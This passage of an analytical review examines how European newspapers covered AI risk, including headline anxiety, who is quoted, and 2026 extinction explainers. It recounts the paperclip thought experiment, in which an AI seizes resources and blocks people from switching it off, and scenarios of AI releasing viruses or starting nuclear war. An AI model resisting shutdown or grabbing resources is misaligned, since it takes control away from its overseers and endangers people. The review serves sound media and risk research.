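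A program then labelled the sentences with semantic frames, a concept from linguistics. A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word calls to mind, together with the roles in it, and is different from a news frame. The verb "warn", for example, calls to mind a speaker and something to beware of. Because the program also records the roles, researchers can distinguish a sentence in which AI gives a warning from one in which somebody warns about AI.

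The number of labels for warnings rose from 37 before the launch to 845 after it. Much of this growth reflects the increase in articles, from 132 a month to 842. Ryazanov and colleagues therefore compared warnings as a share of all labels, and that share tripled. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose less, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

Two of the labels show a change in how writers described risk. The share of the first, which applies to sentences that identify who or what is in danger, such as the invented example "AI puts translators' jobs at risk", grew by 39%. The share of the second, which applies to sentences that name a danger but need not identify whom it threatens, such as "experts discussed the risks of AI", grew by 87%.

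Two of the researchers checked this by reading 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from before ChatGPT's launch and half from after. The share that presented AI as the source of danger rose from about a third to about two thirds. The share about broad or unspecified dangers roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. The share about existential risk rose from about 11% to 17%, but mentions of other dangers grew faster, especially vague ones, fraud and cheating. Among sentences that presented AI as dangerous, the share about existential risk therefore fell from about one in three to about one in four. AGI was mentioned in 1.9% of articles in both periods.

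Some of the vagueness in these warnings comes from the method, because the researchers analysed only sentences that mention AI explicitly. If a reporter wrote "Experts warned about AI" and explained in the next sentence that "it" could help criminals imitate people's voices, the analysis left out the explanation and the warning looked vague.

The collection ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so it includes reporting on the pause letter but almost none on the statement. The rise in warnings was therefore well under way before extinction became front-page news.

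### The AI anxiety index

A headline can also unsettle readers by how it describes AI, whatever danger it mentions. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, tried to measure this quality, which they call AI anxiety. They mean the unease that news conveys by portraying AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of people, like an alien humanity had come across instead of a product companies build. The opposite of an anxious headline in their sense is a sober one, which need not be positive.

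The researchers had good reason to look beyond sentiment, which can be hard to judge and can miss differences in anxiety. In October 2022 *El País* published the headline "Artificial intelligence to detect breast cancer in the poorest women". It mentions disease and poverty but may be very good news, so even a human coder might hesitate to call it positive or negative. *The New York Times* headline "Generative A.I. Is Here. Who Should Control It?" is just as hard to classify, yet it plainly conveys more anxiety.

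Sanguinetti and Palomo built the index as follows:

1. They chose the leading national and the leading regional newspaper from each of five countries: Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Eight of the ten papers are therefore European.
2. From a media database they gathered online headlines about AI from June 2022 to May 2023. Removing duplicates and false hits, such as Shakespeare the "bard", left 1,682.
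3. They recorded features of each headline that earlier research had linked to anthropomorphism, uncertainty about the future, neglect of the people behind AI, or clickbait.
4. They dropped five features that fitted poorly with the rest and kept nine.
5. They put the nine on a common scale and ran a principal component analysis, a statistical technique that condenses many measurements into a few combined scores. It gave three scores for each headline.
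6. They added the three scores together and converted the total to a scale from 0 to 10.

Most of the features are simple enough to check by eye. The table applies them to the two headlines.

| Feature that raises the score | *El País* | *The New York Times* |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the subject of a verb | Unclear, as there is no full sentence | Yes ("is here") |
| The verb describes a human action | Unclear ("detect") | No |
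| Question mark, exclamation mark or ellipsis | No | Yes |
| Personal or possessive pronoun | No | Yes ("it") |
| Words for the future or uncertainty | No | Possibly ("should") |
| Few named people, places or organisations | Yes | Yes |
| Easy to read | Less so | Yes |
| AI replaces, escapes or endangers people | No | Possibly (loss of control) |

The *New York Times* headline gets the higher anxiety score, as expected, but several of its points come from its plain style. Short words and a direct question raise the score, and they also make a headline easier to understand.

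After ChatGPT's launch, the average score rose by 10.59%. It rose by 61.41% in the regional papers and fell by 6.82% in the national papers. *El País* was the only national paper whose score rose, by 12.94%. Of the three for which the article gives figures, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* had the largest fall, 19.66%. Over the whole year, the *Manchester Evening News*, *The Guardian* and *The New York Times* had the highest scores. The Galician paper *La Voz de Galicia* had the lowest. Its headlines were often about local people and institutions, which lowers the score.

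Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that papers that suddenly began writing about AI lacked the expertise for balanced coverage. The *Münchner Merkur*, for example, published almost 38 times as many AI headlines after the launch as before it. Their explanation is plausible, but the regional increase of 61.41% is weaker evidence than it looks. The article gives separate increases for four of the five regional papers, and all four are smaller, ranging from about 16% to 59%. A change in the mix of papers probably explains much of the difference. *La Voz de Galicia*, the calmest paper, published 79 of the roughly 102 regional headlines before the launch, but only about a third of those after it.

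Suppose, for illustration, that *La Voz de Galicia* always scores 2 and every other regional paper always scores 4. The actual change in the mix would then raise the regional average by more than a third, even though no paper had changed its style. The other four regional papers also had only about two dozen headlines between them before the launch, so their starting scores are uncertain. According to the study, such imbalances may have distorted its results.

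The percentages are also hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. A rise from 2 to 3 is an increase of 50%, but if the scale ran from 5 to 15, the same rise would be from 7 to 8, or 14%. The direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

The nine features may not measure a single thing. The usual check is a reliability coefficient, in this case McDonald's omega, which is close to 1 when the features rise and fall together. Researchers commonly look for at least 0.7, but the index reached 0.587 only after the five weakest features were removed. The count of named people and places tended to move in the opposite direction from the other features. The index is therefore better understood as a set of loosely related habits of headline writing than as a measure of anxiety.

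A peer reviewer asked how Sanguinetti and Palomo had made sure that GPT-4o applied their definitions correctly when it coded headlines for dangerous scenarios. They replied with the text of their instructions and said they had compared the results with those of several sentiment tools, then coded by hand the headlines for which the methods gave different results. This check misses errors that the methods share, and the article gives no accuracy figure. One of the four questions they put to GPT-4o was whether AI appeared as dangerous because people could use it to "discriminate, kill, disinform, steal, etc.", so a headline about biased software can raise the score in the same way as one about a machine uprising.

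Another reviewer asked why headlines alone were enough. The authors pointed to earlier studies that had used them, and argued that clickbait and anthropomorphism are strongest in headlines. That makes headlines a good place to look for these problems, but a poor basis for estimating how anxious the tone of whole articles is.

The index also does not measure accuracy. The invented headline "AI model shuts down its own watchdog" from the background section was accurate, yet it would score points for making AI the subject and giving it a human verb. Experts disagree about how far AI systems can act independently of people, so a high score may sometimes reflect a justified worry.

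### "AI thinks", "AI says"

Anthropomorphic language describes machines in words that normally apply to people. It accounted for part of the regional increase in the index, because regional headlines more often made AI their subject and described it as doing something human. It does not always accompany the other features. The *Manchester Evening News* had the highest anxiety score but seldom presented AI as acting, while *Ouest-France* and the *Münchner Merkur*, in the middle of the ranking, often did.

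In running text the trend went the other way. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of sentences that describe AI as thinking, believing, speaking or doing something similar fell from 3.22% before ChatGPT to 2.33% after it. The number of such sentences still rose from 190 to 1,011, because there was much more news about AI. An ordinary newspaper reader would therefore have met them far more often than before.

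The decline came from one type of story going out of fashion. In the summer of 2022, new image generators inspired many stories about what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like at 50, 60 or 70. This formula made up more than a fifth of the earlier anthropomorphic sentences. After ChatGPT launched, it gave way to sentences in which chatbots "said" or "claimed" things, which also have little to do with fear of AI.

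Anthropomorphic language is hard to code, even for people. The two researchers who read the sentences agreed on only 65% of those from before the launch and 59.5% of those from after it. One, a computer scientist, tended to see established technical terms or no anthropomorphism at all. The other, a social scientist, more often saw human qualities projected onto a machine. Even the technical term "machine learning" began as a comparison with people. When experts differ this much, the quality of an automated count is limited by the definition it uses.

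Lack of space in headlines probably encourages human verbs. "Chatbot gives wrong medical advice" fits in a headline, but an account of who trained, released and failed to test the system would be too long. *The Independent*'s headline about Matt Clifford's remarks also uses a human verb, making AI the subject of "kill". The effect on readers is less clear. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an experiment by Inie and co-authors, who found that describing technology in human terms does not necessarily make people trust it more.

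### How all the results can be true

Coverage can become more alarming while remaining mostly positive. In Sanguinetti and Palomo's anxiety study, positive sentiment in headlines fell by 26.46% after ChatGPT's launch and negative sentiment rose by 58.84%, but positive headlines outnumbered negative ones in both periods.

As AI news grew, the share of articles with danger-related language in the collection by Ryazanov and colleagues rose by only seven percentage points, but their number rose from about 50 a month to about 377. Articles without such language also increased, from about 82 a month to 465. People could therefore be right to remember 2023 as a year of many warnings or of many product launches.

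Warnings about AI are common in this news, but most concern something other than extinction. Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 9.0% of European articles about harms, and societal risks such as job losses and deception in more than half. A large share of articles about harm also doesn't make the press negative overall. An article can describe a harm in one paragraph under a cheerful headline, and a classifier given only the headline will label it positive.

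The studies also cover different periods. The two that found growing alarm compare the months before and after ChatGPT's launch and stop at the end of May 2023. The count of existential risk covers 34 months and the sentiment analysis 43, so the weeks in which extinction was front-page news are a small part of both.

None of the researchers weighted articles by how many people saw them, so extinction stories could make up a much larger or smaller share of what Europeans read than of what outlets published.

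## Who is quoted on AI risk in German, French, Dutch and other European papers

Few journalists have the training to judge a warning about AI, so they quote other people, and whom they choose affects which dangers readers hear about. A chatbot engineer, a privacy campaigner and a philosopher would probably each name different risks in the same product. The usual complaint is that industry has too much say. In 2018 Brennen, Howard and Nielsen called British coverage of AI "an industry-led debate" because companies' product announcements dominated it. Researchers elsewhere in Europe have since found evidence for and against that claim. They studied AI or its risks in general, and extinction is only a small part of what they counted.

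### Germany: as many academics as businesspeople

*Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, examines 905 articles about text-generating AI published between November 2022 and April 2024. The articles came from ten German titles, including the tabloid *Bild*, the weekly *Der Spiegel* and several regional papers. Software picked out people's names, then a coder kept only those who were quoted, directly or indirectly, and classified them by hand. That left 1,247 appearances by people who said something about language models, the systems behind chatbots.

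Businesspeople made 375 of these appearances (30.1%) and people from science 372 (29.8%). Politicians and officials made 149 (12%), a smaller share than in debates about Covid-19 or climate change. Elon Musk appeared 33 times and Sam Altman 32 times, together only about 5% of the total.

These figures do not suggest that industry controls the story. But Lüders and colleagues also asked what kind of knowledge the speakers had, and here the balance looks worse. They classified about 730 of the appearances as expert:

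- People who can build AI systems made up 41%. About four fifths of them came from AI or software companies.
- People who assess the consequences of AI made up 25%. Half were scientists, and the others included the novelist John Grisham and the head of a consumer organisation.
- People who study and explain how the technology works made up 20%. Nearly all were scientists.

Many of the academics who balance the businesspeople in the overall count were therefore talking about ethics or social effects. Newspapers quoted two people who build AI for every independent specialist who could say whether a system worked as its makers claimed. This worry is more specific than industry dominance, and it matters for existential risk because much depends on technical questions about what a system can do.

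The imbalance is less certain than the coding makes it look. Lüders and colleagues often inferred expertise from a speaker's employer. In their worked example, they count Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as an expert in developing AI because he works for Google, although his remark only compares AI with fire and electricity. The 41% therefore partly reflects who employs the speakers rather than the technical information they gave. Two coders also agreed less well on expert status than researchers normally want, and Lüders and colleagues treat those results as tentative.

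"Business" is also a wider category than "the AI industry". Between July and September 2023, just over half of the businesspeople appeared as users of AI or as people affected by it. A publisher who has tried ChatGPT at work, for example, counts as business but does not sell chatbots. People from AI and software companies who build the technology accounted for only about 19% of all appearances.

In April 2023, just after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, builders and people who assess consequences overtook ordinary users among the people quoted. Ordinary users had dominated the early coverage. Lüders and colleagues suggest that the letter changed how journalists saw chatbots, from a tool to try out to a technology that needed expert judgement. That is plausible, but the month's figures include only 46 builders and 24 assessors, and the change did not last.

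### Who states the risks in Belgium, Spain, France and Portugal

The German count includes anyone who talked about language models, whether hopeful or worried. Two other research teams counted only statements of risk.

González-Arias and López-García (2024), in *Rethinking the Relation between Media and Their Audience*, read 290 texts that mentioned AI in January 2024, from *Le Soir* in French-speaking Belgium (82), *El País* in Spain (86), *Le Figaro* in France (91) and *Público* in Portugal (31). They found 271 statements of risk and sorted the speakers into seven groups. The most common source was the writer of the article (35%), followed by researchers and experts (26%), public institutions and international organisations (15%), politicians (10%), technology companies (8%), other news organisations (3%) and a mixed group that included readers and the Pope (3%).

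The larger study covers only Spain. For *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026) collected 2,705 texts published by six outlets between December 2022 and November 2023 and searched them for the word "risk". Journalists and media made up 28.6% of the voices, governments and regulators 25.6%, business 21.5% and academics 15.9%. Members of the public and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) made up about 4% each.

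The table excludes journalists and news organisations from the two counts of risk statements and shows recalculated shares, so that these results can be compared with the German ones.

| Speakers | Germany, 2022–2024 | Four countries, January 2024 | Spain, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 30% | 13% (technology companies only) | 30% |
| Academics and experts | 30% | 42% | 22% |
| Politicians and public bodies | 12% | 40% (with some NGOs) | 36% |

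Businesspeople are far from a majority in every column. The Spanish count comes closest to supporting the complaint, since businesspeople outnumber academics there, but people from government outnumber both. It includes few NGOs or ordinary users, so "industry and government" would describe the people quoted better than "industry" alone.

Journalists were the largest group of speakers in both studies of risk statements, so many warnings came from the newspaper itself, with no source for readers to assess. A count of speakers cannot show whether a writer reached the judgement independently or picked it up from a company's press officer.

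### France: being named and being quoted

The strongest claim about industry comes from France. In 2016–2019, according to Tsimpoukis, in *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, industry and government sources monopolised the discussion of AI in the press. The study covers 13,795 articles from nine national newspapers, published between January 2012 and June 2022. Software extracted the names of people and organisations and mapped those that often appeared together. Four large clusters emerged for 2016–2019:

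- big technology companies and their bosses, such as Google, Apple and Mark Zuckerberg;
- French and European politics, with President Emmanuel Macron and the European Commission;
- carmakers;
- defence, aerospace and security companies such as Airbus and Thales.

A small cluster around the left-wing newspaper *L'Humanité*, a trade union, the Communist Party and the national ethics committee was the exception.

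But the software counted mentions, so it treated an article attacking Google the same as one repeating Google's press release. The choice of newspapers also favours companies, because half of the articles came from two business dailies, *Les Échos* and *La Tribune*, and business dailies write about companies whatever the subject. "Monopolise" is therefore too strong for this evidence. The data also end five months before ChatGPT was launched.

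Tsimpoukis is more convincing on what prompted journalists to write. Risk became a distinct theme in 2015, when an open letter about autonomous weapons was widely covered because people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had signed it. The number of articles reached a new high in 2018, the year Macron announced a national AI strategy. Famous people and the state could thus get newspapers to write about AI without controlling what everyone then said about it.

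The objections grew more concrete when the city of Nice tested facial recognition at its carnival in 2019. *Libération* quoted a local opposition politician as saying, "As citizens, we have no control." From 2020, *L'Humanité*, *Libération*, *Le Monde* and *La Croix* shared a vocabulary of facial recognition, freedoms and regulation, while *Les Échos*, *La Tribune* and *Le Figaro* wrote more about the economy and innovation. Tsimpoukis describes this as a split between left and right. It may partly be a split between general and business newspapers, since *Les Échos* and *La Tribune* are business dailies.

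Tsimpoukis also analysed about 3.6 million posts on X and 63,213 on Facebook. From 2016, apocalyptic scenarios made up about 5% of the French Facebook material, mostly in groups devoted to mysticism and literature. One post listed a machine takeover alongside zombies, mutants and extraterrestrials. These posts show little sign of influence from AI companies.

### Do different speakers bring different risks?

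González-Arias and López-García sorted their 271 statements into fourteen categories of risk. Manipulation of public opinion was the largest (25%), followed by general disarray and uncertainty (13%), the use of content without permission (13%) and job disruption (12%). The other ten ranged from loss of privacy (8%) and growing inequality (7%) to bias, environmental damage and deaths in armed conflict (2% each). The four newspapers differed widely in the risks they emphasised and the sources they relied on.

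| Share of risk statements or speakers (%) | *El País* | *Público* | *Le Soir* | *Le Figaro* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk: manipulation of public opinion | 25 | 16 | 10 | 42 |
| Risk: general disarray and uncertainty | 22 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Risk: use of content without permission | 11 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Risk: job disruption | 16 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Speaker: researcher or expert | 22 | 32 | 38 | 19 |
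| Speaker: politician | 12 | 9 | 0 | 17 |
| Speaker: technology company | 9 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

*Le Figaro* relied most on politicians and warned most about the manipulation of public opinion. The two findings may be related, since politicians have reason to care about elections. But the researchers published no breakdown of which speakers named which risks, so the warnings may have come from other speakers.

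The differences also do not establish national traditions. González-Arias and López-García suggest that *Le Figaro*'s concern may reflect political polarisation in France, and that *Público*'s interest in copyright may reflect Portugal's cultural policies. With one newspaper per country and one month of coverage, they could not separate the influence of the country from that of the paper's politics or the week's news. *Público*'s risk figures are all multiples of four, which suggests a total of about 25 statements, so a single article could have changed them noticeably.

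Events that month explain some of the pattern. The World Economic Forum had just ranked misinformation among the most serious global risks, and *The New York Times* was accusing OpenAI of using its articles without permission. Newspapers themselves have a stake in copyright. *Le Figaro* quoted the head of a French online publishers' federation, who called its members the "raw material" suppliers of the AI industry.

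Coverage of the AI Act allows a closer look at particular speakers. The Act, the European Union's law on AI, has been in force since August 2024. It bans some uses of AI and sets stricter rules for riskier systems. For *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act*, Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez (2026) collected 306 items about the Act published in *El País*, *El Mundo*, *El Español* and *El Diario* between January 2020 and August 2024. They removed duplicates and fragments, then used software to help code the texts for themes and tone.

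Risk was the most frequent theme, which is unsurprising in coverage of a law that classifies AI systems by risk and does not show that the papers were alarmed. Corporate lobbying was coded 79 times and digital activism 62 times. Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez conclude that the coverage favoured the lobbyists' perspectives over those of digital rights groups.

The gap in the counts is modest, and attention to lobbying is a poor measure of sympathy for it. The researchers themselves report that journalists presented technology companies as pushing back against the Act and linked the companies' power to the need for regulation. A company trying to weaken the Act would probably not have wanted that coverage.

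*El Diario* quoted activist groups such as European Digital Rights (EDRi) and AlgorithmWatch on facial recognition, surveillance and discrimination, and *El País* quoted EDRi's Ella Jakubowska on similar subjects. *El Español* named no digital rights group and wrote about the Act mainly from the institutions' point of view. Activism appeared most often alongside human rights, elections and ethics, while lobbying appeared alongside obstacles to the law, AI risks and the market in data.

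These links are weak, however. Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez treat a connection as meaningful only if two codes appear together at least 15 times, and no pairing with lobbying or activism appears more than nine times. The examples from *El Diario* and *El País* are better evidence than the network of codes.

More direct evidence on speakers and framing comes from the United States. Vicsek and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, checked whether articles in elite American newspapers cited people directly invested in developing AI products. They treated university researchers with such a stake like executives, and found that the speakers' position significantly influenced how articles framed AI. If this holds in Europe, the German division into business and science leaves out an important distinction between academics with and without a commercial stake, because some may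 have had products of their own.

### Whose view the papers adopt

The Dutch evidence is about newspapers' outlook on AI rather than whom they quote. The two can differ, because a newspaper can quote a company to contradict it or adopt the company's outlook without quoting anyone. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises research by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, who compared *De Volkskrant* with *The New York Times* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. They found less hype than critics of the press had claimed. All three papers instead tended towards what the researchers call "open-ended technological inevitability", writing as if AI will transform society whatever anyone does, though nobody knows whether the result will be good or bad.

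Comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change were common in all three newspapers, and Magalhães and Smit connect them with existential fears. The comparisons fit poorly with the idea that AI is inevitable, since governments have negotiated limits on both warheads and emissions. A writer who compares AI to nuclear weapons may be arguing that it can be controlled.

Magalhães argues that journalists served the interests of big technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. A company plausibly benefits if nobody considers doing without its product, but that does not establish that journalists took the idea from companies. Campaigners who fear AI also describe it as an onrushing force, usually to persuade governments to act. The university's summary has no count of speakers and no separate results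 for *De Volkskrant*, so it cannot show where Dutch journalists got the idea.

García-Orosa and colleagues write that some technology companies could be promoting existential risk to divert attention from immediate harms and avoid regulation, a suspicion that AlgorithmWatch shares. Their evidence is what journalists and critics said in the Spanish press. *El País*, for example, suggested that "one possible explanation" for the open letters of 2023 was that companies preferred politicians to debate the apocalypse. In *El Confidencial*, a former Google lawyer said that "these guys" benefited from the hype. Such passages are good evidence that the suspicion reached Spanish readers, but they do little to establish the companies' motives.

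Counting the business figures quoted does not show whether readers met more alarm or more reassurance, because these speakers disagreed about AI risk. The Spanish outlets quoted the investor Marc Andreessen comparing people who worry about AI risk to an apocalyptic cult, and Meta's Nick Clegg comparing the fears to old panics about radio and the bicycle. Musk, however, had signed the pause letter while preparing an AI company of his own, and *20 Minutos* asked whether he was buying time.

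Quoting academics doesn't necessarily add a contrasting view either. *Forget the killing machine*, a post from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, discusses a 2026 German article that presented AI as an existential threat. The article quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton on the chance that AI will destroy humanity. A researcher coding sources by profession would record one businessman and one academic, which looks balanced, although both men were giving a warning. The post criticises the article for giving readers no context for either man's estimate.

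### How much of this concerns extinction

Of these studies, only García-Orosa and colleagues' has a separate category for dangers to humanity as a whole. This category, "Risks to civilisation and humanity", was the largest in the Spanish press, with 152 of 547 statements (27.7%). Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in only 9.0% of European articles that described a harm. The two figures are compatible because the Spanish category also included autonomous weapons, espionage and disinformation campaigns that could destabilise societies.

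The search word probably raised the Spanish figure further, because writers who discuss extinction often use the phrase "existential risk", while a story about redundancies can describe the harm without the word "risk". Even if each of the 152 statements came from a different text, fewer than 6% of the 2,705 texts in the collection would contain one.

These statements peaked at 42 in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, when government voices also peaked, at 50. García-Orosa and colleagues attribute an earlier rise, to 31 in May, to the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. But the centre published it on 30 May, so it can explain only what appeared in the last two days of that month.

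In the other studies, extinction is either marginal or grouped with other concerns. Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez applied the code for existential and philosophical risk 32 times in the AI Act coverage they studied, compared with 277 times for data and privacy. González-Arias and López-García put threats to human survival under "general disarray and uncertainty", along with the stress of rapid change and the rivalry between the United States and China, so at most 13% of their risk statements concerned survival.

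Two of the examples García-Orosa and colleagues print from that category came from outside the AI industry. *Público* quoted Jerry Brown, a former governor of California who chairs the organisation behind the Doomsday Clock, listing AI beside nuclear bombs and dangerous pathogens. *El País* printed a remark about AI's unprecedented "intrinsic risk" in an interview with Iban García del Blanco, a negotiator of the AI Act. Two examples are too few to show who usually raises the subject. The researchers recorded both the speaker and the type of risk, but they published the totals separately, so the totals don't show this either.

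## European explainers after the Anthropic resignation of September 2026

The second wave of coverage began with warnings from inside the industry. On 8 September 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after four months. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, quotes the announcement in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* Coxon said that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague, publicly agreed and estimated the probability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to manage the pace of AI development.

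Regional papers in Germany had the story by the next morning. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Drastische Mahnungen*, a report from the news agency dpa, introduced it as a warning from the "engine room" of AI. dpa used the German verb form for reported speech, which marked the claim that the technology was too dangerous as Coxon's opinion and not the agency's. English has no such form, so reporters have to rely on their choice of verb. The American news site Axios wrote in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that researchers had "publicly acknowledged" a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within ten years. "Acknowledged" implies that the claim is true, which is defensible here because "non-zero" is such a weak claim. Matt Clifford had said much the same in 2023, whereas Coxon's claim was considerably stronger.

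The Science Media Center Germany, which collects expert comments for the press, asked nine academics about Amodei's proposal, including the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson and the international lawyer Silja Vöneky. In *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (2026), Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues favoured regulation and testing. The centre summarised their view as being that the risks are real but hard to measure.

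### Seven headlines

European news outlets published explainers within days of the resignation. In Germany, the *Stuttgarter Zeitung* published *Düstere Warnungen* (2026) and *Weltuntergang durch KI* (2026), the public radio station Deutschlandfunk published *Forscher warnen vor Super-KI* (2026), and the news broadcaster n-tv published Stoppel's *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?* (2026). Two French technology sites also published explainers: Clubic ran Rochefort's *IA hors de contrôle* (2026), and Numerama ran *L’IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l’humanité ?* (2026). The Swiss news site watson.ch published Huber's *Wie KI die Menschheit auslöschen könnte* (2026).

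These seven are a selection from three countries and cannot represent the European press. They do allow a close comparison of headlines, pictures and standfirsts (the short summaries under headlines), which are the parts people see when they scroll past an article without opening it.

| Explainer | Headline, translated | People mentioned in the standfirst |
|---|---|---|
| Stuttgarter Zeitung, 12 September | "Can AI wipe out humanity? And if so, when and how?" | An expert who warns |
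| Deutschlandfunk, 14 September | "Researchers warn of super-AI: is the end of humanity looming?" | More and more developers who warn, other experts who find this exaggerated |
| Rochefort, 15 September | "AI out of control: what might a disaster scenario really look like?" | Specialists who fear a catastrophe |
| Stoppel, 16 September | "How could a super-AI wipe out humanity?" | The Anthropic employee who left, some insiders |
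| Stuttgarter Zeitung, 18 September | "The end of the world through AI: just scaremongering?" | Some leading thinkers who warn, others who call it science fiction |
| Huber, 27 September | "How AI could wipe out humanity – 6 scenarios" | "Even the developers", who warn |
| Numerama, 3 October | "Could AI really cause humanity to disappear? 5 scenarios under scrutiny" | Nobody |

Only two of the seven standfirsts mention anyone who doubts the danger, and none names anyone. A reader who saw only the standfirsts would learn that experts are worried, but not who they are or what their expertise is. The articles themselves can be more specific. Deutschlandfunk, for instance, names Amodei and Sam Altman in its second paragraph.

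The headlines divide roughly into those about whether AI could wipe out humanity and those about how it could. Asking how takes for granted that it is possible, though someone can explain how a bridge might collapse without expecting it to. British papers neglected the question of how in 2023, when Horváthová found that writers quoted a warning and then changed the subject, so the 2026 explainers were an improvement in that respect. But readers have little reason to follow a detailed account of a disaster unless it might really happen, so publishing one implies that it might.

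All the scenarios use "could" (*könnte* in German, *pourrait* in French). The word is accurate but conveys almost nothing about likelihood, since it fits a chance of one in ten as well as one in a billion. On 10 September, watson.ch had published Löpfe (2026), *Wird KI die dritte Supermacht?* ("Will AI become the third superpower?"). Its standfirst describes a growing fear that "the superintelligence" *will* wipe out humanity. "Will" is fair because the sentence reports a fear, but "the" makes a system that nobody has built sound as if it already exists. The headline goes further by putting AI alongside states.

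"Really" is nearly as common as "could". It appears in the headlines of Rochefort and Numerama, and Walsh uses "actually" instead. The word implies that others have exaggerated and that the writer will correct them. Editors may like it because they can put the end of humanity in a headline while promising readers a sober account.

### The paperclip thought experiment

Stoppel's article has the line "Fate as a paperclip" above its headline. The phrase refers to a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom that appears in several of that autumn's explainers. The AI in it isn't hostile, but the thought experiment has shaped how newspapers describe a hostile AI more than any other story has.

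A superintelligent system might have the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It would start by running its factory well. It would then try to get more metal, energy and money, because these would let it make more paperclips. It would also try to prevent people from switching it off, since that would stop production. Eventually it would treat everything else, including people, as a source of atoms for paperclips. The system would not become angry or make a mistake in its reasoning at any stage. It would be doing what its designers asked for, and the mistake would be in their request.

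Bostrom's story is meant to show that great intelligence does not guarantee sensible aims, since a machine could be brilliant at pursuing something pointless, and that a harmless aim can lead to terrible means if nothing limits it. Stamps would work as well as paperclips in the story. He chose something trivial to show that the danger does not depend on anyone wanting to build a weapon.

A forecast has to give reasons for thinking that developers will build such a system, that its goal will be this simple, that it will gain control of the physical world and that nobody will stop it in time. The thought experiment assumes all of this to explore what would follow. Physicists use Schrödinger's cat in a similar way, without claiming that anyone has carried out the experiment.

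Newspaper readers can easily mistake a thought experiment for what insiders expect to happen. In the standfirst, Stoppel mentions insiders who consider extinction a real risk within a few years, and in the next sentence promises a thought experiment that shows how this might happen. Stoppel rightly calls it a thought experiment, but the order of the sentences suggests that the insiders expect something like the paperclip story, when they may well be worried about something else.

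*Fünf Szenarien, wie KI die Menschheit auslöschen könnte* (Schmitz, 2026), in the Cologne newspaper *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger*, lists five routes to disaster that a researcher had described. Its headline begins "Paperclips could be enough", which leaves less room for a careful reading because it presents the paperclips as a cause of death. The standfirst adds a local angle by mentioning that the researcher agrees with a Cologne politician.

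Taking the paperclip story literally can also make readers too relaxed. Someone who hears that experts fear a machine that makes paperclips may conclude that the experts are irrational. The argument for existential risk depends on the general claim that developers cannot yet specify what people want, not on anything particular to paperclips.

### Walsh's five scenarios

The researcher in the Cologne headline is presumably Walsh, whose own list of five scenarios appeared that same week and includes paperclips. His text travelled a long way. The Conversation, a site on which academics write for the general public, published it, the Australian Human Rights Institute reprinted it, and so did the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, as Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026). Numerama published a French version on 3 October. Walsh puts the scenarios in order from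 the least to the most probable:

1. *We'll never know.* People can no more predict how a superintelligence would kill them than a dog can imagine thermonuclear war.
2. *Paperclips.* The thought experiment, treated as a possible event.
3. *Bioweapons.* A superintelligent AI makes and releases a deadly virus.
4. *Nuclear war.* AI helps to start one.
5. *Social collapse.* AI brings unemployment, disinformation and division.

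After each of the first three, Walsh tells readers what "the good news" is. He writes that superintelligence is perhaps still some way off, though he concedes that AI has just solved one of the seven most famous problems in mathematics. He says a paperclip machine would need planning permission, and environmental activists would block its bulldozers. A virus that kills everyone is hard to make, he adds, because viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly.

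The serious point behind Walsh's joke about planning permission is that being clever does not give anyone power, and even very intelligent people meet resistance. He compares the paperclip factories to data centres, which communities already oppose. But his objection is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes an AI that submits its plans to the council and waits, rather than one that can persuade the council to approve them. It also doesn't address the choice of goals, which is what the paperclip story is about.

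The reassurance about viruses is better, with two qualifications. Walsh is describing a tendency in viruses that evolved naturally, which someone designing a virus would try to avoid. "Not everyone" could also still mean almost everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND similarly argues that extinction is harder to bring about than people imagine. A disease that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave about eight million people alive. That could easily be a permanent collapse, which philosophers count as an existential catastrophe even without extinction.

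Walsh's ranking is unusual because the scenarios also run from the vaguest to the most precise. A more detailed story is normally less probable, since every added detail must also come true, although people often feel it is more probable. The order can still be right because the first three scenarios, as he describes them, require a superintelligence, while a nuclear war or the breakdown of a society does not.

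Numbering caused a smaller problem. Walsh's headline promises the "top 5 scenarios", and in most such lists number one is the strongest. But the Australian Human Rights Institute gives number one to the scenario Walsh considers least likely. Information Age reversed the numbers, perhaps for this reason, so that the article counts down from five to one.

### What a list of scenarios leaves out

A list helps newcomers by replacing a vague dread with specific events that they can examine separately. A reader who finds the paperclip scenario ridiculous can still take the risk of bioweapons seriously.

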